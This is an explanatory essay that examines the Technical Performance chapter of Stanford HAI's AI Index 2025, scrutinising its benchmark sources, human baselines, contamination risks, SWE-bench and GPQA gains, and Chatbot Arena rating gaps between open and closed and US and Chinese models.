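# The Technical Performance chapter of Stanford's AI Index 2025

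## What the chapter is and where its numbers come from

"Technical Performance" is the second chapter of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The chapter uses test scores, user votes and comparisons with human performance to show how far AI systems advanced during 2024. It covers language, images and video, speech, coding, mathematics, reasoning, robots, self-driving cars, and AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor.

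The AI Index began in 2017 as an offshoot of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. Stanford HAI published the eighth edition on April 7, 2025, according to its news page *AI Index 2025* (2025). Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International directed the edition, and Nestor Maslej of Stanford edited it. A steering committee from universities and industry leads the Index. Its 2025 members included Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google, whose companies' models appear throughout the chapter's charts. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) lists Clark as co-director with Perrault. Nothing in the chapter suggests that these ties affected which scores it included.

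The 2025 edition is no longer current. The successor chapter in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists a gold-medal score for an AI system at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, up from silver the year before.

The 2025 chapter opens with ten highlights. Scores on MMMU, GPQA and SWE-bench, three tests introduced in 2023, rose steeply within a year. Models that anyone can download nearly caught up with closed ones, Chinese models nearly caught up with American ones, and the gaps between the leading models narrowed. OpenAI's o1 spends extra computation on reasoning before it answers, which is known as test-time compute. It scored 74.4% on a qualifying exam for the Mathematical Olympiad, against 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but it cost nearly six times as much and took 30 times as long. (The body of the chapter gives about 40 times, which better fits its timings of 29.7 and 0.72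 seconds.) Researchers kept building harder tests, and the top models did very badly on some of them. Video generators improved, and a model with 3.8 billion parameters passed a score that had taken 540 billion parameters two years earlier. Models still could not reliably solve arithmetic and planning problems for which logical methods give provably correct answers. AI agents beat human experts at AI research tasks with a two-hour limit but lost to them with a 32-hour limit.

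### Benchmarks and their weak points

Most of those findings rest on benchmarks. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), a review of benchmark quality, uses the term for a dataset and metric that a research community has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. More simply, a benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, is a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, and a model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right. The difference between two such scores is in percentage points, so a rise from 40% to 60% is 20 percentage points. A human baseline is the score of a chosen group of people on the same benchmark.

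A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so high that it no longer separates them. GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems from OpenAI, was close to saturation by the end of 2024. The best score was 97.72%, and several models from other developers scored around 96%.

Contamination, where a model's training data includes benchmark questions, is a different problem. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, where benchmark questions often appear. A model trained on a question may reproduce the answer without being able to work it out, and its score then overstates its ability. Benchmark makers can encrypt their questions, or tag them with a unique string so that developers can filter them out of training data. But Reuel and colleagues point out that benchmark makers cannot force developers to filter them out.

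The chapter also sorts models by who can access their weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama 3.3. A closed-weight model such as GPT-4o is available only through its developer's product or programming interface, and a few, such as Google's Med-Gemini, are not available outside the company. Developers of open-weight models often withhold the training data and underlying code, so these models are not necessarily open-source.

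### How the Index team collected its scores

The Index team picked the benchmarks and looked up published scores for each one rather than running any of them itself. It charted either the best score per year or a ranking of the top models, with a line for the human baseline where one existed.

The chapter's appendix lists a source for each of 29 benchmarks. For 14, the team used the benchmark's own public leaderboard. For six, it used Papers With Code, a site that gathered scores from research papers, and for one of those six it also used a company's launch post. The remaining scores came from a code repository, the papers that introduced or tested the benchmarks and, for OpenAI's o3, a YouTube video.

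OpenAI's o3 holds the chapter's top scores on GPQA, SWE-bench and the mathematics test FrontierMath, although only testers whom OpenAI had selected could use the model at the time. The appendix lists the o3 launch video as a source for GPQA, FrontierMath and the puzzle test ARC-AGI, and the passage on SWE-bench links to the same video. The appendix dates the video to December 2025, eight months after the report came out, but the correct year is 2024. The video is about the least detailed source on the list, since it gives scores with little information about the prompts, the number of attempts or the computing budget behind them.

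Stanford HAI says openly that it assumed the scores companies reported were "accurate and factual." This is hard to reconcile with the front of the full report, where Stanford HAI describes the Index's mission as supplying "rigorously validated" data. Any validation of the scores in this chapter came from the leaderboard, paper or company that published them. That may be the only practical way to cover 29 benchmarks every year, but it means the same chart can include both developer-reported scores, which are published by the company behind the model, and outside testers' measurements.

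The chapter gives two cut-off dates for its data. A footnote near the start dates the whole chapter's data collection to early January 2025, while the benchmarking section and the appendix date it to mid-February. February fits the contents better. The top score on MATH, a set of competition problems, is from OpenAI's o3-mini, released at the end of January 2025, and the top score on a harder version of MMLU is from DeepSeek-R1, released on January 20. Some of what the chapter presents as the state of AI in 2024 therefore dates from the first weeks of 2025.

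### Eight benchmarks on one human scale

The chapter's broadest claim is that by 2024 there were "very few task categories where human ability surpasses AI." The evidence is a chart of eight benchmarks from 2012 to 2024, ranging from ImageNet (sorting photographs into categories) to GPQA Diamond (the hardest part of a set of graduate-level science questions). The team mentions 11 tasks in the text but says it chose one benchmark per task, which would make eight. The 11 is probably left over from a draft.

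To put eight tests on one axis, the team divided the best model's score on each test each year by the human baseline for that test. For example, on MMMU, a set of college-level questions that combine text and images, the best model scored 78.2% and the human baseline is 82.6%. Dividing 78.2 by 82.6 gives 0.947, so the line for MMMU ends at about 95% of the baseline. A value of 105% would mean a score 5% higher than the human baseline.

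The table applies the same division to the chapter's top scores on four of the eight benchmarks. The last column shows the value a perfect score would give.

| Benchmark | Top model score | Human baseline | Share of baseline | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 78.2% | 82.6% | 95% | 121% |
| MMLU | 92.3% | 89.8% | 103% | 111% |
| MATH | 97.9% | 90% | 109% | 111% |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.7% | 81.2% | 108% | 123% |

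MATH and GPQA Diamond end up almost level, but a model at 109% of human performance on MATH answers nearly every question correctly, while one at 108% on GPQA Diamond still misses about one in eight. Scores at the bottom of the scale aren't directly comparable either. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) reports that random guessing scores 22.1% on the questions its human experts also answered, which would put a guesser at 27% of human performance on the Index team's chart.

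The larger difficulty is which people the models are compared with. For MMMU, Yue and colleagues recruited 90 college seniors, three for each of 30 subjects. Each student answered 30 questions in their own subject and could consult textbooks. The paper gives a worst, a medium and a best expert result: 76.2%, 82.6% and 88.6%. The Index team used the medium one. The top model's score is 103% of the worst result and 88% of the best, so whether AI had passed humans on MMMU depends on which students it is compared with.

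The human baseline for MATH is one person's score. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, describes a test in which university students had an hour to solve 20 randomly chosen problems, calculating by hand. A three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right, which is the 90% on the chart, and missed the other two because of arithmetic mistakes. A student who does not like mathematics got eight. Hendrycks and colleagues offered this as a rough comparison and added that an expert with enough time should in theory score 100%. Each problem is worth five percentage points, so the 7.9-point lead over humans that the Index team reports is fewer than two problems.

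The 89.8% expert score for MMLU is an estimate, since no group of experts sat the test. Hendrycks and colleagues explain in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) that they used the 95th-percentile score on the real exam behind a set of questions where they could, such as about 87% for the US medical licensing exams, and made educated guesses for the rest. They also tested ordinary people, recruited through the online job site Amazon Mechanical Turk, who averaged 34.5%. If the Index team had used that figure as its baseline, the best model would be at 268% of human performance instead of 103%.

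*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) sets a stricter standard for human baselines. It calls for a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work under the same conditions as the AI system, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. None of these three baselines comes close to meeting that standard. They also err in different directions, since a gold medalist scores higher than most people could, while a ban on calculators lowers human scores. The chart shows that the best models had passed, or nearly passed, the figure used to represent human performance on these tests, which is a narrower finding than the claim about human ability.

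### The chapter's own warnings

The Index devotes two pages to problems with benchmark scores, including nonstandard prompting. When Google launched Gemini Ultra, it reported an MMLU score obtained by having the model write out its reasoning first. Other developers had not done this, so the scores were not comparable. The Index does not use its own top scores on GSM8K and the coding test HumanEval as examples, though both belong to a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet running with a special prompting strategy called HPT.

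Stanford HAI also notes that models have done worse in independent tests than in their developers' announcements, by up to five percentage points on MMLU. That is twice the best model's 2.5-point lead over the human baseline on that test. The team cites a study by the data company Scale that found signs of contamination in many models' GSM8K results. It also mentions LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers regularly add new questions that models are unlikely to have seen.

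The longest warning is about benchmark quality and draws on *BetterBench*, whose lead author, Anka Reuel, was also on the AI Index staff and contributed to this chapter. Reuel and colleagues checked 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria covering design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. At least two of them reviewed each benchmark, giving it 0, 5, 10 or 15 points per criterion, and they considered an average of 10 reasonably good. MMLU scored lowest, at 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. The Index team includes both in its human-performance chart without noting this difference in quality.

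For 14 of the 24 benchmarks in the review, the makers had neither run the same model several times nor reported any statistical uncertainty. A model's score can shift from one run to the next, and a reader of the chapter who doesn't know by how much can't tell whether a one-point lead is real. For 17 of the benchmarks, the makers supplied no easy-to-run script for reproducing their original results, and for four more the script covered only part of them.

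The Index team repeats both counts correctly, then adds that most of the benchmarks had inadequate documentation. That seems inconsistent with the review, where documentation averaged 10.1, just above the reasonably good mark. The weak area was implementation, which averaged 6.2. The review also has limits, which its authors acknowledge. It weights every criterion equally, however trivial, and does not assess whether a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure, so a benchmark can score well and still be a poor test of reasoning.

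The ten highlights include none of these warnings. The sixth mentions that older benchmarks are saturated, but only to explain why researchers are building harder ones. The chapter's web page, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), consists of the same ten highlights and a link to download the full text, so visitors who do not follow the link will not learn that the team accepted companies' scores without checking them.

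## Scores on fixed tests: the one-year gains on MMMU, GPQA and SWE-bench

The chapter's first highlight is that AI systems mastered new benchmarks faster than ever. Stanford HAI supports this with one-year gains on MMMU, GPQA and SWE-bench. A comparison with an older benchmark, MATH, also gives the claim about speed some support. A model passed the human baseline on the hardest part of GPQA after about a year, whereas no model had passed the human baseline on MATH, which came out in 2021, when the 2024 edition of the Index appeared.

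### What the tasks look like

MMMU has 11,550 college-level questions in 30 subjects, and nearly all include an image. A model might have to read limits off a table and apply them to a word problem, or answer an engineering or medical question from a diagram. About 94% of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a short written answer. The score is the percentage of correct answers, and the human baseline of 82.6% comes from college seniors.

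The Index team's MMMU chart uses only the 900 validation questions, which those students also answered. Yue and colleagues intended these for trying out prompts and settings, and kept another 10,500 questions as the test set. Several models in their results did clearly better on the validation questions. LLaVA-1.6-34B, for example, scored 51.1% on them and 44.7% on the test set. The chapter's top MMMU score may therefore be a few points higher than the same model would get on the test set.

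GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in subjects such as biology, physics and chemistry. Subject experts wrote them to be hard to answer with a web search. Developers mostly report scores on the Diamond set, the hardest part, where expert validators got 81.2% right.

SWE-bench tests programming. Each task starts with a bug report or feature request that someone filed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The AI system receives the report and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, and has to write a change that resolves the issue. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) collected about 90,000 code changes from 12 popular Python projects and selected those that resolved a reported issue and also touched the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after the human programmer's fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing.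 This left 2,294 tasks.

A system gets credit for a SWE-bench task only if its code change passes all the associated tests, including a median of 51 that check whether older functions still work. The 2025 chapter has no human baseline for SWE-bench, although every task comes with a human programmer's fix.

### How large the gains were

The table compares the best scores at the end of 2023 with the best the Index team had found by early 2025. The last column gives the share of errors removed. On MMMU, for example, the best model got 40.6% of the questions wrong at first and 21.8% a year later, a reduction of 46%.

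| Benchmark | Late 2023 | Early 2025 | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 59.4% (Gemini) | 78.2% (o1) | 18.8 | 46% |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% (GPT-4) | 87.7% (o3) | 48.9 | 80% |
| SWE-bench | 4.4% (model not named) | 71.7% (o3) | 67.3 | 70% |

The SWE-bench gain is more than three times the MMMU gain in percentage points. But MMMU scores started at 59%, so they couldn't have risen by 67 points as SWE-bench scores did. The two gains are much closer when measured by the share of errors removed, and GPQA has the largest gain on that measure.

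A score depends partly on luck, because a different set of equally hard questions would give a slightly different result. The standard error of a score is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score and n is the number of questions, and a 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way. The chapter doesn't give the size of GPQA's Diamond set, which is only part of the full 448 questions. The range around o3's 87.7% would be 3.0 points either way with 448 questions and about 4.6 with 200.

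A gain of 48.9 points is far too large to be luck. Even o3's 6.5-point lead over the experts is outside both ranges, though the calculation doesn't include the uncertainty in the experts' score.

### Test-time compute

OpenAI's o1 and o3 hold all three top scores, and both rely on test-time compute. While GPT-4o starts answering almost immediately, o1 first works through a chain of reasoning, breaking the problem into smaller steps and checking its results.

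In OpenAI's figures, o1's lead over GPT-4o varies a lot from test to test. It was 65.1 points on AIME 2024 (the Olympiad qualifying exam), 34.5 on MATH and 26.7 on GPQA Diamond, but only 2.8 on MMLU. GPT-4o already scored 88% on MMLU, so there was little left to gain. MMLU questions also probably depend more on knowing facts than on working through many steps.

Over the year, scores on GPQA Diamond rose from 38.8% (GPT-4) to 50.6% (GPT-4o), 77.3% (o1) and 87.7% (o3). About three-quarters of the gain came with the reasoning models, o1 and o3. These scores don't isolate the effect of test-time compute, since o1 may differ from GPT-4o in other ways too.

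The chapter's results for ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples, allow a cleaner comparison. o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with a computing budget above the benchmark's $10,000 limit. Because the model was the same, the 11.8-point gain presumably came from the extra computation.

OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and $60 per million output tokens for o1, six times its prices of $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. A model that reasons at length also produces more tokens, so the cost per question probably rises by more than a factor of six. The charts for the three benchmarks leave out both the price and the longer wait for an answer.

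### How much depends on o3

OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, and reported the scores on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench itself. Most outsiders could not yet use the model, so they could not check the scores.

The one-year gains are large even without o3. The next-best scores are 77.3% on GPQA Diamond, from o1, and 64.6% on SWE-bench, from an agent named W&B Programmer O1 crosscheck5. With these scores, the error rate fell by about 63% on both tests. But the claim that AI had passed human experts on GPQA depends entirely on OpenAI's score for o3, which was unreleased, because o1 was still below the expert validators' 81.2%.

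OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, shortly after the chapter appeared. For MMMU, the 2026 edition of the Index uses scores from Vals AI, an outside tester that measured 80.4% for the released model. That is slightly above the 78.2% in the 2025 chapter, so the MMMU gain seems to hold up. For GPQA, Stanford HAI repeats the 87.7% from OpenAI's announcement.

The 2026 edition gives GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, a SWE-bench score of about 72.8%, only one point above the score OpenAI had announced for o3. Progress on this test may have slowed sharply, or OpenAI may have tested o3 under more favorable conditions, for example with more computation or more attempts per task. The 2025 chapter doesn't give enough detail about the test set-up to tell which explanation is right.

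### Where the 4.4% comes from

Stanford HAI attributes the 4.4% to the best model of late 2023, without naming it, and says its SWE-bench charts use the Verified subset. But OpenAI and the SWE-bench team only created that subset in 2024, to deal with faults in the original tasks. According to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), these faults included vague problem descriptions and overly specific tests, which can reject a working fix because it differs from the one the test's author had in mind.

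The 4.4% figure does not appear in the 2023 results of Jimenez and colleagues either. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the full set and 3.00% of SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks. It solved 4.8% when they gave it exactly the files that the human programmer had edited. Most likely, someone later scored Claude 2 on the Verified tasks and got 4.4%. In that case, the 4.4% and the 71.7% refer to the same tasks. If the 4.4% came from the full set instead, some of the gain would come from the removal of faulty tasks.

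Another weakness of the comparison is that some of the improvement comes from the software around the model. Claude 2 had to write its fixes from files selected by a simple keyword search, which in almost half of the tasks missed every file that needed editing. By late 2024, many of the top entries were agents, which can search the code themselves, run it and try again. For the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI dealt with this by charting only Verified results from models run with the same agent program.

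The 2026 edition reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose "from approximately 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025." These can't be raw scores, because the highest score in the same edition's SWE-bench chart is 76.8%, from February 2026. The sentence accompanies a chart of scores relative to human baselines, so the 60% is almost certainly a percentage of a human baseline.

The edition's passage on SWE-bench doesn't give that baseline. But if a raw score of about 77% counts as close to 100%, then 60% corresponds to a raw score of about 46%, well below o3's 71.7% and below the next-best system's 64.6%. The team seems to have used a different 2024 score from the one in its previous edition, and it doesn't explain why.

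### Contamination and faulty questions

Researchers published all three benchmarks in 2023, so developers could have trained their 2024 models on the questions, deliberately or not. The contamination study the chapter cites is about GSM8K, and the chapter presents no such check for MMMU, GPQA or SWE-bench.

SWE-bench looks the most exposed, because the human programmers' fixes are public on GitHub. Jimenez and colleagues tested for this by comparing tasks from before 2023 with later ones, which the models were less likely to have seen. Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. GPT-4, tested on only a quarter of the tasks, solved 1.96% of the older ones and none of the newer ones. Jimenez and colleagues found the overall result promising, but it is weak evidence about o3. The models tested solved so few tasks that copying would have been hard to detect, and o3 came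 out more than a year after them, when the SWE-bench tasks had long been public.

Yue and colleagues told the people collecting MMMU's questions to prefer those whose answers were not right beside them, such as questions answered at the back of a textbook. This lowers the risk that a model saw the answers with the questions in training, but doesn't remove it. GPQA's questions are hard to answer by searching the web, but that doesn't protect the test once a model has trained on them.

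Models also improved on tests that were too new to have leaked into their training data, which is the best reply to the contamination worry. The International Mathematical Olympiad uses new problems every year, and Google's AI systems scored 28 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the puzzle test, came out in 2025, and by February 2026 the best model scored 84.6%. These results make it unlikely that memorized answers explain most of the progress, though they don't show whether contamination inflated any particular 2024 score.

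Faulty questions usually lower scores, since a model can lose points for a correct answer. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find them, based on which questions dozens of models got right and wrong. On a sound question, models that do well on the rest of the test should succeed more often than models that do badly. If that pattern is missing or reversed, a human expert reviews the question.

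The experts checked 50 suspicious questions on each of nine benchmarks. Some questions were ambiguous and others had wrong answer keys. In other cases the automatic grader made a mistake, such as accepting "$7" but rejecting "$7.00." On the worst benchmark, 42 of the 50 questions (84%) had a real flaw.

In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI cites this work for an error rate of 42% on GSM8K. That seems to be a count misreported as a percentage, since 42 of 50 questions, or 84%, were flawed. The 84% isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark either, because the researchers picked those 50 questions for looking suspicious. An earlier audit had marked 88 of 997 GSM8K questions, or about 9%, as invalid.

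The study's nine benchmarks did not include MMMU, GPQA or SWE-bench, so it gives no error rate for them. But Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from the third-lowest score on GSM8K to the second-highest after the test was revised, which shows how much a few bad questions can matter near the top of the scale. Small gaps between top models on GPQA Diamond are therefore somewhat suspect. The one-year gains are much more reliable, because a few bad questions could not produce a rise of 49 or 67 points.

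### Human level, and where the tests stand now

In early 2025, AI had passed a human baseline on only one of the three tests, GPQA Diamond, where o3 scored above the experts. On MMMU, o1 was 4.4 points below the students, and SWE-bench had no human baseline.

Even passing a human baseline would not have meant human-level ability. Yue and colleagues warn that a high MMMU score is not enough to show expert-level AI, because a given score has no established link to the performance of skilled adults. Later results support this warning. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 88.2% on MMMU, just below the best human result of 88.6%. A month later, the top model on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, was right about half the time, compared with about 90% for people.

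MMMU and GPQA Diamond now leave little room for higher scores. Four models scored between 86.7% and 88.2% on MMMU in early 2026, and the best score on GPQA Diamond reached 93% in 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, the top ten systems scored between 70.8% and 76.8% in February 2026, led by Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. Developers have since released stronger models, so the top scores on all three tests are best treated as minimums for late 2026.

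## User votes and test gaps: open against closed models, the US against China

Stanford HAI's claims about which models lead rest mainly on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Its scores come from these votes, not from an answer key like those used for MMMU and GPQA. The research organization LMSYS launched the site, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, in 2023.

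### How Arena turns votes into scores

A visitor types any prompt and gets two answers side by side, from "Model A" and "Model B." *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists four voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site picks the two models and reveals their names only after the vote, so users can't simply vote for a brand. By early 2025, users had cast more than a million votes.

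The site ranks AI models with a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). Ranking them by their share of wins would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents than others. The method gives each AI model a single strength and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. The method can also rank two models that have never met, through the opponents they share.

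The last step puts the strengths on a scale that looks like chess ratings. Zhu (2024), in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, reproduces Arena's code, which sets a starting rating of 1,000 and a scale of 400. If one model leads another by d points, its expected win rate, leaving ties aside, is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

*ArtifactArena* (2026), a benchmark with the same formula, notes that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Predictions depend only on the difference d, so adding the same number to every rating doesn't change them, and the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Arena describes multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000 as "a purely cosmetic transformation."

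Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. But the average conversation in their data had only 1.3 turns, so the votes provide little evidence about long tasks. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that leaderboards based on such votes measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions.

### What the percentages mean

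Stanford HAI reports these gaps in Arena scores:

| Comparison | Earlier gap | Later gap |
|---|---|---|
| Top closed-weight over top open-weight model | 8.04% (January 2024) | 1.70% (February 2025) |
| Top US over top Chinese model | 9.26% (January 2024) | 1.70% (February 2025) |
| First over tenth model | 11.9% (2023) | 5.4% (early 2025) |
| First over second model | 4.9% (2023) | 0.7% (2024) |

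The Index team calculated these percentages by dividing one rating by another. In February 2025, the top closed-weight model had 1,385 points and the top open-weight model had 1,362. The 23-point difference is about 1.7% of 1,362. According to the rating formula, users would prefer the closed-weight model about 53% of the time.

Arena adds 1,000 points to every rating. If it added 2,000, the scores would be 2,385 and 2,362, and the gap would shrink to 0.97%. If it added none, the scores would be 385 and 362, and the gap would grow to 6.4%. The leader would still win 53% of the time in both cases, so the percentage gap doesn't measure how much better a model is.

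The gaps did narrow, though. The chart starts at 1,100 points, and if the top open-weight model scored between 1,100 and 1,200 in January 2024, it trailed the top closed model by 8.04%, or 88 to 96 points. The top closed model's expected win rate against the top open-weight model therefore fell from roughly 63% to 53% in about a year. The top US model's expected win rate against the top Chinese model fell from roughly 65% to 53%.

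The chapter gives no margins of error for these ratings. Chiang and colleagues reported an average of 8,000 votes per model in early 2024, which would put the 95% range at roughly 8 points either way. With that many votes, a 23-point lead is probably real, but a lead of a few points could easily be due to chance.

### Two highlights, one comparison

The chapter's chart of selected companies shows that the 1.70% gap between closed and open models and the 1.70% gap between the US and China come from the same two models. Google's best model, which is American and closed-weight, scored 1,385, and DeepSeek's, which is Chinese and open-weight, scored 1,362. Stanford HAI lists the gaps as separate highlights, so a reader could easily mistake them for independent findings.

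DeepSeek's entry is probably its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Without DeepSeek, the open-weight results on the chart look much weaker. Meta's best model scored 1,269 points, 116 fewer than Google's. That 9.1% gap is wider than the overall gap between closed-weight and open-weight models a year earlier, and it implies that users would prefer Google's model 66% of the time.

The chart leaves out some companies, including Alibaba, so DeepSeek may not have been the only open-weight developer near the top. But *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open models by region, also finds that the best Chinese open model, DeepSeek-V3, passed the best American one on Arena in December 2024. Chinese open models still led in January 2026.

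Google and OpenAI each have four models in the chapter's top ten for January 2025. The other two are DeepSeek-V3 and Step-2-16K-Exp. Some of the narrowing between first and tenth place therefore comes from two companies entering several similar models each. This qualifies Stanford HAI's interpretation of the narrower gap as a sign that high-quality models now come from "a growing number of developers."

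### Gaps on fixed tests

The AI Index also compares the best US and Chinese scores on four benchmarks. It measures the gaps in percentage points, so the zero-point problem doesn't apply.

| Benchmark | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 17.5 | 0.3 | 98% |
| MMMU | 13.5 | 8.1 | 40% |
| MATH | 24.3 | 1.6 | 93% |
| HumanEval | 31.6 | 3.7 | 88% |

The gap between closed-weight and open-weight models on MMLU similarly fell from 15.9 points to 0.1. Stanford HAI attributes this to Meta's Llama 3.1 and, later, DeepSeek-V3.

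Saturation can shrink such gaps even if the weaker model doesn't catch up in ability. Suppose the stronger model's odds of answering a question correctly are always twice the weaker model's. When the stronger model scores 50%, the weaker one scores 33%, a gap of 17 points. When the stronger one scores 95%, the weaker one scores 90%. When the stronger one scores 98%, the gap is only 2 points, even though the stronger model makes about half as many mistakes.

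The best models already scored near the maximum on MMLU and MATH, which left little room for a gap. MMMU had more room, and the US kept most of its lead there, as one would expect if saturation explained part of the convergence. But MMMU also requires models to interpret images, so the remaining 8.1-point gap could partly reflect a specific weakness of Chinese models in that area.

Saturation can't explain all of the narrowing, because a Chinese model still had to improve a great deal to come within 1.6 points of the best US score on MATH, and Arena has no maximum score. The test results support the claim that Chinese models were catching up, but a 0.3-point gap on MMLU is poor evidence that they had caught up.

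### Private testing and the Llama 4 dispute

About three weeks after the chapter came out, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) challenged Arena's reliability in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data on 2 million votes and 243 models. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on Arena, and they disclose this.

Singh and colleagues complained mainly that Arena let companies test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result. Because scores depend partly on luck, the best of several tends to be too high. They counted 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic labs.

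To test the effect, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can pick the higher score benefits from that noise. Singh and colleagues' simulation does little to show how large the benefit is, since they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's side, adds that the result depends entirely on how much variation they assumed.

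LMArena itself estimates that a score gains about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. This seems about right for identical models, because the standard error with 3,000 votes is roughly 6 points, and the best of 50 scores would on average be a little over two standard errors too high. Even so, 11 points is almost half of Google's 23-point lead over DeepSeek. There is no evidence that Google's score was inflated by that much, but any inflation would mean that the chapter overstates the lead of closed-weight models.

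When a company's versions of a model actually differ, LMArena considers it a real improvement if the company finds the one users like best. Its team called this "a positive thing" in a statement quoted by The Decoder. But Singh and colleagues worry that companies are fitting their models to Arena's users without making them better in general.

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena, which puzzled users who didn't find it that good. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one people could use, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Critics also suspected Meta of training on benchmark questions. Stanford HAI reports in its 2026 edition that Meta disputed the criticism.

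Singh and colleagues also complain about unequal access to data. Companies can collect the prompts that users send to their models, and Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the total. LMArena replied that open models had a share of 40.9%, much more than the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. But the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues give another 29.7% for open-weight models, for a total of 38.6%, so the two sides hardly disagree. Still, 124 open models together received slightly less data than Google and OpenAI combined.

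When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to votes by real users. But the prompts come from Arena, so some benefit in those votes is likely.

LMArena promised to label retired models clearly. It also said that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

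### The 2026 edition's revised gaps

For its 2026 edition, Stanford HAI switched to Arena scores with style control. According to LMSYS (2024), this method adds the length of the answers and the number of headers and lists to the statistical model. If users tend to vote for longer or more heavily formatted answers, the method removes that advantage from the language model's rating.

The table shows the new gaps, with the win rates that follow from the formula.

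| Date and comparison | Scores | Gap | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, US over China | 1,405 (o1), 1,400 (DeepSeek-R1) | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026, US over China | 1,503 (Claude Opus 4.6), 1,464 (Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview) | 39 | 56% |
| March 2026, closed over open | 1,503 (Claude Opus 4.6), 1,454 (GLM-5) | 49 | 57% |

Style control cuts the US lead in February 2025 from 23 points to 5, which is close enough to call a tie. It also puts OpenAI's o1 first instead of a Google model. The 2025 chapter's conclusion that the gap had nearly closed holds up, and if anything the gap was smaller than the chapter reported.

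Stanford HAI says that the gap between open-weight and closed-weight models "reopened" in 2025, while the US-China gap has "effectively closed." The different wording is hard to justify, because the two gaps differed by only 10 points in March 2026, and the US lead had grown to almost eight times its February 2025 size.

Stanford HAI says the gap between open-weight and closed models was smallest in August 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B was 7 points behind the best closed model. With style control, Meta had therefore nearly caught up before DeepSeek did. But DeepSeek-R1 is also open-weight and was 5 points behind in February 2025, so the gap was at least as narrow then.

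By March 2026, the best open-weight model was no longer also the best Chinese model. GLM-5 led the open-weight models, but Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, a closed Chinese model, scored 10 points higher. The gap between open and closed models can therefore differ from the gap between the US and China, which the 2025 chapter's matching figures made easy to overlook.

### Export controls and the missing moat

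Stanford HAI notes that DeepSeek reported training R1 with a fraction of the usual hardware, and that the release raised doubts about US export controls on advanced chips. The release also caused major US technology stocks to temporarily lose more than a trillion dollars in value, according to the 2026 edition.

Chinese models might have been even better without the controls, so a narrow gap doesn't show that the controls failed. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes that the controls constrained Chinese development without stopping it. It adds that Chinese companies can still build on open-weight models that US labs trained on the newest chips.

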